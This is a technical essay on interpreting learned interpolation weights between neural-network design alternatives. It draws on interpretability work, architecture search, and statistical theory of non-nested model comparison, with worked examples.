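# Learned interpolation between design alternatives as evidence in interpretability research

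## What a learned choice between designs is, and what it is used to show

Researchers who build or study neural networks often have two candidate designs for the same part of a model. For example, a layer can summarize a patch of an image by its largest value or by its average. An attention head, the component of a language model that gathers information from earlier words, can spread its weight over all of them or put it on a few. One way to choose is to build both designs into a single model, called a combined model, and let training set a number, called the choice parameter, that controls how much of each design the model uses. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, then treat the learned value as evidence. If the trained model mostly uses one design, they take that design to be the better description of the network or of its data.

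In the plainest case the combined model computes

output = (1 − a)·A + a·B

where A and B are the outputs of the two designs on the same input and a lies between 0 and 1. Fixing a at 0 leaves only A in use, and fixing it at 1 leaves only B; these two settings are the endpoints. Lee, Gallagher and Tu (2015), in *Generalizing Pooling Functions in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built this model for pooling, the step in an image-recognition network that condenses each small patch of values into one number. Their A was the average of the patch and their B was its maximum.

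Training adjusts the interpolation weight a in the same way as every other parameter. A loss function measures the model's errors as a single number, and gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter by a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a is δ·(B − A), where A and B are the outputs of the two designs and δ is the slope of the loss with respect to the combined output. The step therefore depends on how much the two designs differ on a given input as well as on the error. When the designs are max and average pooling, their outputs are equal on a uniform patch, so that patch does not change a.

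If a ends at 0.9, that is weak evidence that the maximum is the right way to summarize a patch, judging by the error rates that Lee and colleagues report on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small labelled photographs. Their network misclassified 9.10% of the images with ordinary max pooling, 8.09% with one learned a for each pooling layer, and 8.11% with a fixed half-and-half mix. The runs with a learned a had a standard deviation of 0.19 points over three trials. Mixing therefore helped, but three trials detected no difference between the learned values of a and the fixed one.

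### Networks and their readable stand-ins

Most of the cases in interpretability concern transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a residual stream, which is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer reads from this sum and adds its output back. Attention layers move information between tokens. They alternate with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each token's vector separately.

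An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a relevance score z for every token it can draw on, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses the weights to average the information from those tokens. The usual conversion is softmax, which gives token j the weight exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k). Exponentials are always positive, so no token receives a weight of exactly zero.

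The single units of a trained network are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to re-express the first network's activations in units that are easier to interpret. The most common such network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes it in two steps. An encoder turns an activation vector h into a long list of coefficients, z = σ(Uh + b), and a decoder rebuilds the vector as Dz + c. U and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that sets many coefficients to zero. Each entry of z is called a latent, and the matching column of D is its decoder vector.

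Training an SAE usually balances two terms, the squared error of the reconstruction and a sparsity penalty on active latents. An L1 penalty is the total size of the coefficients, while an L0 penalty is the number that are not zero. Coefficients of 3, 0 and 1 have an L1 penalty of 4 and an L0 penalty of 2. Halving them all lowers the L1 penalty to 2 but leaves the L0 penalty unchanged, so an L1 penalty favors small coefficients even when the same latents stay active.

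Transcoders and crosscoders are related to SAEs. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, typically for an MLP, so it approximates the layer's computation, whereas an SAE only re-expresses the layer's activations. A crosscoder is a single dictionary of latents shared by several layers or models. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each layer or model.

### Forms of choice parameter

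Choice parameters do not all look like the number a.

| Form | What the model computes | Ends of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing weight a | (1 − a)·A + a·B | 0 gives A alone, 1 gives B alone |
| Gate g | g·C, for a component's output C | 0 suppresses C, 1 passes it unchanged |
| Threshold θ | x if x > θ, otherwise 0 | 0 gives the ordinary ReLU function; a high value silences the unit on almost every input |
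| Learned exponent α | α-entmax of the attention scores | 1 gives softmax, 2 gives sparsemax |
| Decoder norm | the length of a latent's decoder vector in each model or layer | length 0 in one model leaves the latent to the other |

Mixing weights can be used with any number of alternatives. *DARTS* (2018), short for differentiable architecture search, designs networks automatically. It runs every candidate operation at a given place in the network at once and mixes their outputs, using a softmax over trained numbers to set each operation's share. It treats that share as the operation's "strength" and keeps only the strongest operations when the search ends.

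A gate can depend on the input. In the gated pooling of Lee and colleagues, a small learned filter sets the proportion of maximum to average for each patch, which lowered the CIFAR-10 error to 7.90%. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), a learned gate on the attention output cut the mean size of the gated values from 0.71 to 0.05, so most of the gates were nearly shut.

Many SAEs use a function called JumpReLU, which gives each latent one trainable threshold. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) plots these thresholds for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, and they seem to rise from layer to layer. The rise could reflect how the later layers represent things, or it could just reflect larger values in those layers, since a threshold is in the same units as the values it cuts off and would rise if they grew.

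The learned exponent needs a formula. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, replaced softmax with α-entmax, which gives token j the weight

[(α − 1)·z_j − τ]₊ ^ (1/(α − 1))

where the subscript + turns negative numbers into zero and τ is whatever constant makes the weights sum to 1. As α approaches 1 the formula becomes softmax. At α = 2 it becomes sparsemax, which can give a token a weight of exactly zero. For two tokens with scores 1 and 0, softmax assigns weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, while sparsemax assigns 1 and 0. The family is still in use: *AdaSplash-2* (2026) is a faster way of computing it.

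A decoder norm is already part of the crosscoder, whereas the other forms are added to a model as a learned choice between designs. Researchers comparing two models use a latent's two decoder norms to judge which model it belongs to, but the sparsity penalty can distort this judgment.

### Training with the network, or fitting to a finished one

In one setting, the choice parameter is trained together with the network around it. Correia and colleagues treated each α as one more weight of a translation model and updated it with the others at every step. The network and the parameter can then adapt to each other. Correia and colleagues note that for any α above 1, the weights that produce the attention scores can rescale them and so make attention sparser or denser. Rescaling has a similar effect under softmax, where α is 1. Multiplying the scores 1 and 0 by three moves the softmax weights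 from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.95 and 0.05, with α unchanged. A learned α therefore only partly determines how sparse a head is, and its value is meaningful only if the alternatives enter the model in certain ways.

In the other setting, the network is already trained and its weights stay frozen. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a trained language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. Training then assigns each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for every input. Researchers should be able to ablate (remove or scale down) pieces with low importance without changing the model's output, even when an adversarial search picks the combination of ablations most likely to change it. Because the language model cannot adapt, the learned importances describe a fixed network, but they still depend on the loss used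 to train them and on how thorough the adversarial search was.

SAEs and transcoders combine both settings, because the language model under study is frozen but the dictionary trains from scratch, together with its thresholds and decoder norms. A learned threshold is primarily a property of the dictionary, and a separate argument is needed to show that it also reflects a property of the language model.

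### Three claims that a value may be asked to support

People use learned values to support three kinds of claims, which differ considerably in strength. The loss claim is that a particular setting lowers a particular loss. The structure claim is that the data or the network's activations have a certain structure. The mechanism claim is that the network computes its output in a certain way.

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate a network that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate separately. Most inputs were random, with many coordinates at zero. One input, with a 1 in each of the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere, was repeated often and made up 5% of the data in one run. The transcoder learned the expected latents, one for each sign of each coordinate, and an extra latent that responded to the repeated input and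 produced the whole answer for it. The length of that latent's decoder vector works as a choice parameter. When it is zero, the transcoder uses only the coordinate-by-coordinate latents, and when it is above zero, the transcoder also uses a memorized answer.

Here the loss claim is true. The extra latent reduces the number of active latents needed for the repeated input from three to one. If each active latent adds λ to the loss, this lowers the loss by 2λ whenever that input appears, or by 0.1λ per input on average when it makes up 5% of the data. Comparing the loss with and without the latent is enough to support this claim.

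The structure claim is also true, because the data contain a repeated point, but the loss alone would not establish it. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether such latents appeared. None appeared without repetition. Even with repetition, a very weak penalty would create little pressure for one to form, so its absence would be weak evidence about the data.

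The mechanism claim is false because the original network does not treat the repeated input specially. Low reconstruction error cannot reveal this, since the memorized answer is correct, but a small change to the input can. Near the repeated point, changing the first coordinate alters only the first output of the original network, whereas through the extra latent it alters the first three. When Olah added a term to the loss that penalized such differences in response, the extra latent disappeared, although some of the remaining latents came out slightly rotated. Olah presents the work as preliminary and low in confidence. It proves that some of the three claims can be true while others are false, but does not establish how often this happens in real language models.

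Even in a full-scale language model, matching the outputs does not guarantee the same mechanisms, as Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) state in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoder latents and, for a given prompt, added back the remaining errors so that the outputs matched the original exactly. To check whether the mechanisms matched too, they perturbed the latents and compared the effects with those their account of the model predicted.

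An untrained network is a useful control for distinguishing the structure claim from the mechanism claim. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic scores of how interpretable latents are failed to separate trained transformers from random ones. A high score may therefore reflect structure in the input text, and is not by itself evidence of a learned computation. Other measurements do separate trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how many of a layer's output latents respond to each input latent, and found these connections consistently sparser in trained networks.

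Shi and colleagues use a finer scale of six levels for claims about a feature, the property that a latent is meant to capture. The scale runs from the feature being statistically present in the activations to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. They caution that one level does not necessarily imply the one below, and that evidence for one level can leave another untested.

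### The case for the practice, and the basic worry

Learning the choice is attractive largely because it takes less compute. The older way to search for an architecture is to train and evaluate many candidates. As *Connection Sensitivity Matters for Training-free DARTS* (2021) explains, the differentiable method compares the candidate operations inside one combined model, so a single gradient-based run replaces many separate ones.

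One training run can also set each part of the network separately. The translation model of Correia and colleagues has six layers, eight heads per layer and three kinds of attention, so it has 144 values of α. Testing every combination of just two options for each would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs. The model learned all 144 values in one run, at 75% of the speed of the softmax model.

Learning the choice also has a scientific benefit, because it limits the influence of the researcher's expectations. A researcher who expects attention to be sparse may tune the sparse version more carefully than the alternative, or stop looking once it performs better. In a combined model, both designs get the same data and training time, and the result can be one that nobody proposed. In the encoder, the part of the translation model that reads the source sentence, the learned values formed two groups, one near 2 and the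 other between 1 and 1.5, which a single setting for all the heads could not have shown. The protection is partial because the researcher still picks the alternatives, the starting value, the learning rate and the penalty.

Gradient descent may favour whichever option lowers the loss most easily from its current position, even if another is the better design or the more accurate description. The clearest evidence comes from DARTS. In *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) studied a model with two possible operations at each of 14 places: a convolution, which is a learned filter, and a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged. The learned shares favoured the skip connection at 12 of the 14 places. Wang and colleagues then kept one operation at a time and retrained the rest of the model until it converged. The convolution gave better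 accuracy at half of the places. In the standard search, choosing operations by how much accuracy fell when they were removed, instead of by their learned share, cut the final networks' average test error from 3.00% to 2.61%. Both methods started from combined models trained in the same way and differed only in how they chose operations from them.

A learned value may not support even a modest version of the loss claim. It describes what helped while every alternative was present in the mixture, and the endpoint it favors may be worse than the other one.

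Sometimes the learned value hardly reflects the alternatives. *A failed experiment* (2024) describes an attempt by the AI company Hugging Face to reproduce Infini-attention, a Google design in which each head mixes ordinary attention to nearby text with a compressed memory of earlier text. The mixing weight is sigmoid(β), where β is a trainable number and the sigmoid function maps it to between 0 and 1. β starts at 0, so the weight starts at 0.5. After training, about 95% of the weights were still near 0.5, which a reader could have mistaken for evidence that nearly every head needs memory and nearby text equally.

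The engineers instead calculated that, at their learning rate, β could move only about 0.03 over the whole run, which confines the mixing weight to between roughly 0.49 and 0.51 whatever the data contain. The even mix was an optimizer artifact, meaning that it came from the training settings rather than the structure of the problem. When they used a much higher learning rate for β, about 95% of the heads still had mixing weights between 0.4 and 0.5. They next suspected weight decay, a standard setting that pulls every parameter towards zero and therefore pulls sigmoid(β) towards one half. They removed it and also trained on sequences with more segments, so that memory would be more useful. The mixing weights then spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with a tenth of the heads above 0.9. Because the engineers made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much each contributed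 to the spread.

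## Putting two alternatives into one model so that the parameter means something

The Infini-attention weights stayed near one half because training could hardly move them. Even with a perfect optimizer, a learned weight can be uninformative if the two alternatives make nearly the same predictions, if both are wrong, or if the weight can change without changing the network's output. These problems come from how the researcher builds the combined model. Statisticians have studied them since the 1960s in work on choosing between rival theories.

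### From rival hypotheses to a single parameter

Most statistical tests compare nested models, where one model is a special case of the other. For example, a straight line is a quadratic curve whose squared term has a coefficient of zero, so we can choose between the two by testing that coefficient. In papers from 1961 and 1962, the statistician David Cox considered "separate families" of models, where no choice of parameters turns one model into the other, as with the exponential and lognormal distributions.

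Cox started from the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the data are under each model after fitting both. For separate families this ratio has no standard scale, so it is hard to know what counts as a large value. Cox's solution was to ask what ratio to expect if model A were true. The test statistic, as *Multi-model mimicry for model selection according to generalised goodness-of-fit criteria* (2019) sets it out, is

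T = log(L_A / L_B) − E_A[log(L_A / L_B)]

where L_A and L_B are the two likelihoods and E_A is the average over data that A generates. If A is true, T is approximately normal with mean zero in large samples. Suppose that the log ratio favours A by 2, but would favour A by 10 on average if A were true. T is then −8, which may be strong evidence against A even though A fits better than B. Winning a comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model is right.

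Cox also suggested another approach, which Atkinson (1970), in *Tests for Discrimination Between Models*, developed in detail. It multiplies powers of the two probability distributions,

f(y) ∝ f_A(y)^(1 − a) · f_B(y)^a

and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. Choosing between models then becomes a matter of estimating a. If A and B each predict a number with normally distributed errors of the same size, the combined distribution is also normal, and its mean is (1 − a)·A + a·B. The mixing weight in a neural network trained on squared error is thus the same parameter that Atkinson studied.

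Atkinson separates several questions that a comparison of models might answer. A test of a = 0 checks whether the data depart from A in the direction of B, and a test of a = 1/2 checks whether the two models fit equally well. A third question is which model is true, assuming that one of them is. Researchers who interpret a learned weight usually want to answer the third question, but the weight cannot establish that one of the models is true.

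### The best weight and its standard error

For squared error, the best weight has a simple formula. Let A and B be the fixed predictions of the two alternatives on each data point and y the target. The loss is

Σ (y − A − a(B − A))²

and its slope with respect to a is zero when Σ (B − A)(y − A − a(B − A)) = 0. Solving for a gives

a = Σ (y − A)(B − A) / Σ (B − A)²

The numerator measures how far A's errors point towards B, and the denominator is the total squared gap between the alternatives. The formula gives 0 if the targets equal A and 1 if they equal B. It can also give values outside this range.

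Now suppose that each target contains independent noise with standard deviation σ. The estimate is a sum of the targets, each multiplied by (B − A)/Σ(B − A)², plus a constant. Its variance is therefore σ²·Σ(B − A)² / (Σ(B − A)²)², which simplifies to σ²/Σ(B − A)². The standard error, or typical size of the error in a, is the square root of this:

standard error = σ / √Σ (B − A)²

With 1,000 data points, σ = 1 and a typical (root-mean-square) gap of 1 between the alternatives, the standard error is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. A learned weight of 0.8 would then be clearly distinguishable from both 0 and 1. If the typical gap is 0.1, the standard error is 1/√10, or about 0.32, and an interval of two standard errors on either side of the estimate is wider than the range from 0 to 1. Restoring the original precision would take 100,000 points. A report of a learned weight should therefore include the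 size of the gap.

Restricting the weight to between 0 and 1 biases the estimate upward when A is exactly right. The unrestricted estimate falls below zero in about half of all samples, and the restriction raises those estimates to zero. In the example with a gap of 0.1, the average estimate is about 0.13, even though B contributes nothing.

Both formulas appear in Davidson and MacKinnon's *Several Tests for Model Specification in the Presence of Alternative Hypotheses* (1980), which shows that the standard error is too large when A is true and the researcher has fitted A to the data used to estimate a. Fitting A removes the part of the noise that A's parameters can absorb, so the estimate of a varies less than the formula implies. A test that uses the formula will then miss some real departures from A. The simplest precaution is to fit A and B on one set of data and estimate a on another.

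### Alternatives that train together with the weight

In most combined networks, A and B have parameters of their own that train at the same time as a. The economists Davidson and MacKinnon point out in *Some Non-Nested Hypothesis Tests and the Relations Among Them* (1980) that the parameters of such a model are generally not all identifiable, meaning that different values can produce the same predictions. Their solution, the J test, is to fit B alone, freeze its predictions, and then fit a together with the parameters of A. If A is true, the estimate of a divided by its standard error follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, and if B is true, the estimate tends to 1.

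Even a value near 1 does not test B, because the standard error in this calculation assumes that A is true. To test B, the researcher swaps the roles of A and B and runs the procedure again. The two runs can reject both models, neither, or just one. Davidson and MacKinnon say they designed the test to check whether a model is adequate, and they recommend other criteria for simply picking the best of a set. The same procedure would work for two designs of a network layer, but each would have to be trained separately first. If it rejected both designs, a single learned weight of 0.6 would not have shown that.

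Freezing B first also helps with a problem that the statistician Robert Davies analysed in 1977. When a is 0, the parameters of B have no effect on the output, so the data cannot determine them. Training still looks for the version of B that reduces the error most, and some version usually reduces it by chance. A conventional test of a single fixed B gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If we test 20 independent versions and keep the best, the chance of a false alarm rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A trainable B has far more than 20 possible versions, although they are not independent.

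Hansen (1996), in *Inference When a Nuisance Parameter Is Not Identified Under the Null Hypothesis*, showed that this matters in practice. Hansen studied threshold models, in which a series follows one equation below some cut-off and another above it. If the two equations are the same, the cut-off has no effect. Hansen used simulation to find how large the test statistic becomes by chance, and concluded that sampling variation might explain a threshold effect that another economist had reported in US economic growth. *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) covers cases where some parameters lose their effect like this and others lie at the edge of their allowed range. A network with trainable branches and a weight confined to between 0 and 1 has both features.

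Physicists face the same difficulties when they compare rival explanations of a signal. *Searching for new physics with profile likelihoods* (2019) describes the weight in its combined model as "a new parameter with no physical meaning" and uses it only to construct two tests, one for each model. In the dark-matter example in *A method for comparing non-nested models with application to astrophysical searches* (2015), a weight between the endpoints would mean that dark matter and known cosmic sources are both present, but the paper does not treat the weight as the proportion of events that come from one source.

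Kamary, Mengersen and colleagues (2014), in *Bayesian hypothesis testing as a mixture estimation model*, take nearly the opposite position and make the weight itself the result. The usual Bayesian method gives each model a probability of being the right one, which can depend heavily on prior assumptions even with a large dataset. Kamary and colleagues instead treat each data point as if it came at random from A or B, and estimate the proportion that came from each. *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015) explains that the true weight is formally 0 or 1, but the method estimates it as if it could take any value in between. The approach also works for more than two models. *Model choice in separate families* (Assane, Pereira and Pereira, 2017) puts three distributions into one mixture and tests hypotheses about their weights.

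Kamary and colleagues prove that, if one of the models is true and the two are clearly different, the estimated weight approaches the correct endpoint as the sample grows. In small samples the average estimate is pulled towards 0.5, so they prefer the median. They also suggest simulating data from each model and fitting the mixture to it, which shows what weight to expect at the actual sample size when that model is true.

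The result changes when B contains A as a special case. Data from A can then be described perfectly either by putting all the weight on A or by using any weight and setting B's parameters so that B matches A. Kamary and colleagues show that the result depends on the prior. They use a Beta(a₁, a₂) prior for the weight on A, where a smaller a₂ puts more prior probability near 1. As the data grow, the weight on A approaches 1 if a₂ is less than the number of extra parameters in B, but stays away from 1 if a₂ is greater. With one extra parameter, for example, the weight approaches 1 when a₂ = 0.5 but not when a₂ = 2.

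Neural networks often combine alternatives where one can imitate the other. For example, a convolution can learn to copy its input, as a skip connection does, so when copying is the best operation, many mixing weights work equally well. Network training usually has no explicit prior to choose among these weights, so the choice depends on the starting values, the penalties and the path of the optimizer.

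### When neither alternative is right

Suppose that A predicts (0, 0), B predicts (1, 0) and the truth is (0.5, 2). The formula gives

a = (0.5·1 + 2·0) / (1² + 0²) = 0.5

and the combined prediction is (0.5, 0), which misses the truth by a distance of 2. It would be wrong to conclude that the truth is half A and half B. Each alternative alone misses by about 2.06, so mixing them removes only 6% of the squared error. Nearly all of the error is in the second coordinate, where A and B agree and are both wrong. Changing the truth to (0.5, 0) or (0.5, 200) would leave the weight at 0.5.

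Under Atkinson's safer interpretation, one half means that the data are equally far from both models. Both may fit well or both may fit badly, and we need the size of the remaining error to tell which.

Atkinson gives a real example from the dating of Plato's works. Plato wrote five shorter dialogues between the *Republic* and the *Laws*, but their order is uncertain. Scholars had classified the sentence endings in each work into 32 patterns of long and short syllables. Cox and Leonard Brandwood had used a single weight to place each dialogue on a line between the two longer works. Atkinson gave each of the longer works its own weight, without requiring the two to sum to 1.

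With a single weight, the *Timaeus* scored 0.25, which suggests a style three quarters of the way from the *Laws* to the *Republic*. With two free weights, it scored −0.05 for the *Republic* and 0.06 for the *Laws*, so it resembled neither. If both weights were zero, all 32 endings would be equally common. The test statistic for the single-weight model was 93, and a value above 10.8 would occur by chance only once in a thousand times. For another dialogue, the *Philebus*, the single weight was 0.95 and the free weight for the *Laws* was 0.92, so the restriction did little harm there. Both methods gave the same estimated order of the dialogues. A single weight can therefore rank cases correctly but still mislead readers about how much each case resembles each alternative.

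Kamary and colleagues simulated the same situation with data from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7. They compared two incorrect models, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With up to 1,000 data points, the weight on the normal model did not approach either endpoint and settled on average between 0.1 and 0.4. The data were normal, but the normal model got less than half of the weight because its width was wrong. Researchers who compare two network designs run the same risk if one of them has a badly chosen setting unrelated to the hypothesis.

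The best value of the weight can also lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Atkinson compared the Poisson and geometric distributions, two models for counts, on 30 simulated observations. The best fit was beyond the Poisson endpoint, in the direction away from the geometric. The departure from the Poisson was small enough to be chance, but a weight confined to between 0 and 1 would have missed it, because it would have stopped at the Poisson endpoint just as it would if the Poisson fit perfectly.

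### How scale can be exchanged for weight

So far A and B have had fixed outputs. If a branch ends in trainable weights, its output can grow or shrink to offset a change in its coefficient. Consider a combined model with separate coefficients,

output = c_A·A + c_B·B

Doubling the weights of branch B doubles its output, and halving c_B then restores the model's original output. The two versions make the same predictions on every input, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even though c_B is twice as large in one as in the other.

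Requiring the coefficients to sum to 1 does not solve the problem. Suppose a = 0.8, so the output is 0.2·A + 0.8·B. Doubling B and dividing A by 3 gives the same output at a = 0.4, since 0.6·(A/3) + 0.4·(2B) = 0.2·A + 0.8·B. When both branches can rescale freely, every value of a strictly between 0 and 1 can produce the same function. In a related case, the entmax exponent trades off against the scale of the attention scores.

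Atkinson encountered this problem in ordinary regression. If one model predicts b₁·x₁ and the other b₂·x₂, a weighted combination of them is a regression on both variables, and the data determine only the product of each weight and its slope. We therefore cannot test whether the two models have equal weight, but we can test whether x₂ is needed at all, because a product of zero stays zero under rescaling. Similarly, we can test whether removing a branch of a network does harm even when the data do not determine that branch's coefficient.

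The size of a layer's activations has the same effect as the size of its weights. Suppose a linear model estimates some signal from two layers, using one reading from each. In both readings, half of the variance is signal and half is independent noise, so the layers are equally informative. The first layer's reading has a norm (typical size) of 1 and the second's has a norm of 10. The coefficients that minimize squared error are then 1/3 and 1/30, or 91% and 9% of their sum.

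The distortion can also go the other way. Without the noise, the first reading equals the signal and the second is ten times the signal, so any coefficients w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + 10·w₂ = 1 give perfect predictions. A very small penalty on the squared coefficients selects w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101, because the larger reading needs a smaller coefficient to produce the same output. The second layer now has the larger coefficient and supplies 99% of the output. The two layers carry equal information in both versions of the example, yet the coefficients favour the first layer with the noise and the second layer without it.

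Dividing each reading by its norm before combining them removes both distortions. The coefficients become 1/3 and 1/3 with noise, and 1/2 and 1/2 without it. Coefficients are comparable only after this kind of normalization, which must apply to the branch outputs as they enter the sum. A trainable scale factor after the normalization would bring the problem back. Normalizing each input separately also discards the size of the activations, which may carry information, so dividing by a single average size measured over a fixed dataset is often better.

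If normalization would change the model too much, the researcher can compare the typical sizes of (1 − a)·A and a·B instead of the coefficients. Rescaling does not change these contributions. They can still mislead when the branches partly cancel, since two large contributions with opposite signs may add up to very little.

### Choices to make before training

The weight should be able to reach both endpoints, and fixing it at either one should reproduce the corresponding original design exactly. A sigmoid only approaches 0 and 1, and its input must be about 4.6 to give a weight of 0.99 and 6.9 to give 0.999. A final weight of 0.95 may therefore mean that a mixture is best, or that training ended while the weight was still moving toward 1. For squared error, it is easy to check which is true by putting the outputs of the trained branches into the least-squares formula. This also shows whether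 the best weight lies outside the range from 0 to 1. Retraining the model at fixed weights also requires exact endpoints.

The alternatives should have similar parameter counts and use similar amounts of compute. Atkinson warns that a comparison of likelihoods favours the model with more adjustable parameters, and the effect on a mixing weight can be extreme. Suppose that A is exactly right, and that B equals A plus a correction with 50 extra parameters, fitted by least squares to the noise in 1,000 points. On those points the formula gives B a weight of exactly 1, because the least-squares correction is already the best size for them and a smaller weight would shrink it. With fresh noise at the same inputs, the expected weight is 0, with a standard error of about 0.14 if σ = 1. Estimating the weight on held-out data removes this bias, but not the advantage of a branch that performs better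 simply because it is larger or does more computation.

Penalties should also treat the alternatives equally. Adding a penalty of c·a to the squared-error loss lowers the best weight by c / (2·Σ(B − A)²). In the earlier example with 1,000 points, a penalty with c = 10 lowers the weight by 0.005 when the typical gap between the alternatives is 1, and by 0.5 when the gap is 0.1. The penalty has more influence when the gap is small because the data then constrain the weight less. Unequal treatment may be indirect, for instance when a sparsity penalty applies to the units in only one branch.

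A single weight for the whole model can hide differences within it. If A is right for half of the inputs and B for the other half, with equal gaps, the best single weight is 0.5, even though no input needs a mixture. Separate weights for each layer, head or type of input would reveal this, but each would be estimated from less data. In the example with a gap of 1, dividing 1,000 points into ten equal groups raises the standard error from 0.03 to 0.10. With ten estimates, it is also more likely that at least one will be extreme by chance. The Plato example shows that it can be worth dropping the requirement that the weights sum to 1, if the outputs are on a fixed scale.

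Finally, the researcher has to decide whether the model should average the alternatives or switch between them. Suppose A always predicts 0 and B always predicts 1. A model that averages them learns a weight of 0.5 whether all the targets are 0.5 or half are 0 and half are 1, and only the remaining errors distinguish the two cases. In a model that switches, like that of Kamary and colleagues, each data point comes from one alternative or the other. If half the targets are 0 and half are 1, this model gives a weight near 0.5 when the noise is small. If all the targets are 0.5, the weight is undetermined, because each target is equally probable under both alternatives.

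If the hypothesis is that a network uses one mechanism or the other on each input, a hard switch matches it better than a soft mixture. A hard switch is harder to train because a small change in the parameter usually doesn't change which alternative is selected, so the gradient is usually zero. A soft mixture is easy to train, but it may perform best at an intermediate value that corresponds to neither alternative.

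## How training dynamics can favour one alternative

In most combined models, the alternatives and the weight between them are trained at the same time. Each training step adjusts the weight based on the alternatives' current performance, so an alternative that learns quickly can gain weight before one that would eventually perform better has had time to improve. The slower one then learns even more slowly, because its gradient shrinks along with its weight.

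### An example with two branches

Consider again a combined model with

output = (1 − a)·u + a·v

where u and v are the outputs of two branches. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(output − t)², for a target t, and write e for the error, output − t. The slopes of the loss are

- for a: e·(v − u)
- for v: e·a

The slope for a depends only on the current outputs. If the output is too low, a moves towards whichever branch currently has the higher output, however good the other could become with more training. The slope for v contains the factor a, so a branch learns slowly when its weight is small and not at all when its weight is zero.

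Suppose the target is 1, u is fixed at 0.8, and v is a trainable number that starts at 0. Let a start at 0.5 and be clipped to between 0 and 1, and let a and v both have a learning rate of 0.5. At the first step the output is 0.4 and the error is −0.6. The slope for a is −0.6 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.48, so a falls by 0.24. The slope for v is −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, so v rises by 0.15.

| Steps taken | a | v | Output |
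|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 |

From then on v gets no gradient, and the slope for a holds a at its lower limit. The output stays at 0.8 however long training continues. Trained alone at the same learning rate, v would have reached 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 in its first three steps, overtaking u, and would then have approached an exact fit. The loss falls at every step, so the training curve doesn't show the problem. Some language models that combine two kinds of attention end up using only one of them in a similar way.

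The outcome depends on the starting values. With very small steps, a and v change in the ratio (v − u) to a, so a² − (v − u)² stays constant during training. In that limit, v can overtake u only if a starts above the initial gap between the branches. Here the gap is 0.8, and a starts at 0.5 and ends at 0. If a starts at 0.9 instead, with the same data and branches, v overtakes u and a ends near 0.5.

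With a sigmoid or softmax weight, a branch is less likely to drop out completely. If a is sigmoid(β) and β starts at 0, a falls only to about 0.45 before v overtakes u, and ends at about 0.47, with v at about 1.23. The combined output is then correct, but v has learned to cancel the error in u instead of matching the target. Without retraining, v alone would be slightly worse than u. This effect, called co-adaptation, means a branch can be useful in the mixture but poor alone, or the reverse.

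Theoretical work describes similar competition in larger networks. *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) analyses networks in which gates switch pathways on and off, and finds that pathways shared by more tasks learn faster. When the initial weights are small, the pathways compete and the loss drops in stages. With large initial weights, the loss falls quickly and smoothly, and the network does not learn a shared representation. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis to ReLU networks. In one of its simulations, pathways that served two contexts learned fastest, and those that served only one stayed inactive, even though all the pathways trained together.

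The alternative that is learned fastest can also be a good one. In *The Neural Race Reduction*, only networks in the racing regime generalized to combinations of input and output that they had not trained on. But this advantage comes from sharing, and there is no general reason for the fastest alternative to be the most accurate.

### Why architecture search favoured skip connections

The largest body of evidence comes from research on DARTS. When it appeared in 2018, the best automatic searches for image networks took 2,000 GPU-days or more, and *DARTS* reported comparable accuracy after 1.5 to 4 GPU-days. Researchers then spent years trying to explain why its learned weights so often favoured skip connections over convolutions.

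At each place in the network, DARTS computes

output = Σ p_o · o(x), with p_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_k)

where o runs over the candidate operations and the numbers α are the choice parameters. It splits the data in two and sets a two-level objective:

choose α to minimize L_val(w\*(α), α), where w\*(α) minimizes L_train(w, α)

Here w stands for the ordinary network weights, and L_train and L_val are the losses on the training and validation data. The objective scores each setting of α by how well the network performs after training with that setting. Training to completion for every setting would take too much compute, so DARTS alternates between one step on w and one step on α, and looks at most one training step ahead when it updates α. It therefore compares settings using partly trained networks.

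In the two-branch example, the full objective would rule out a = 0, because v could then never improve the fit. It would not favour any positive value over another, since v can adjust to give an exact fit for each of them. A better approximation to the objective would therefore prevent the error of choosing a = 0, but it would not make the weight identifiable.

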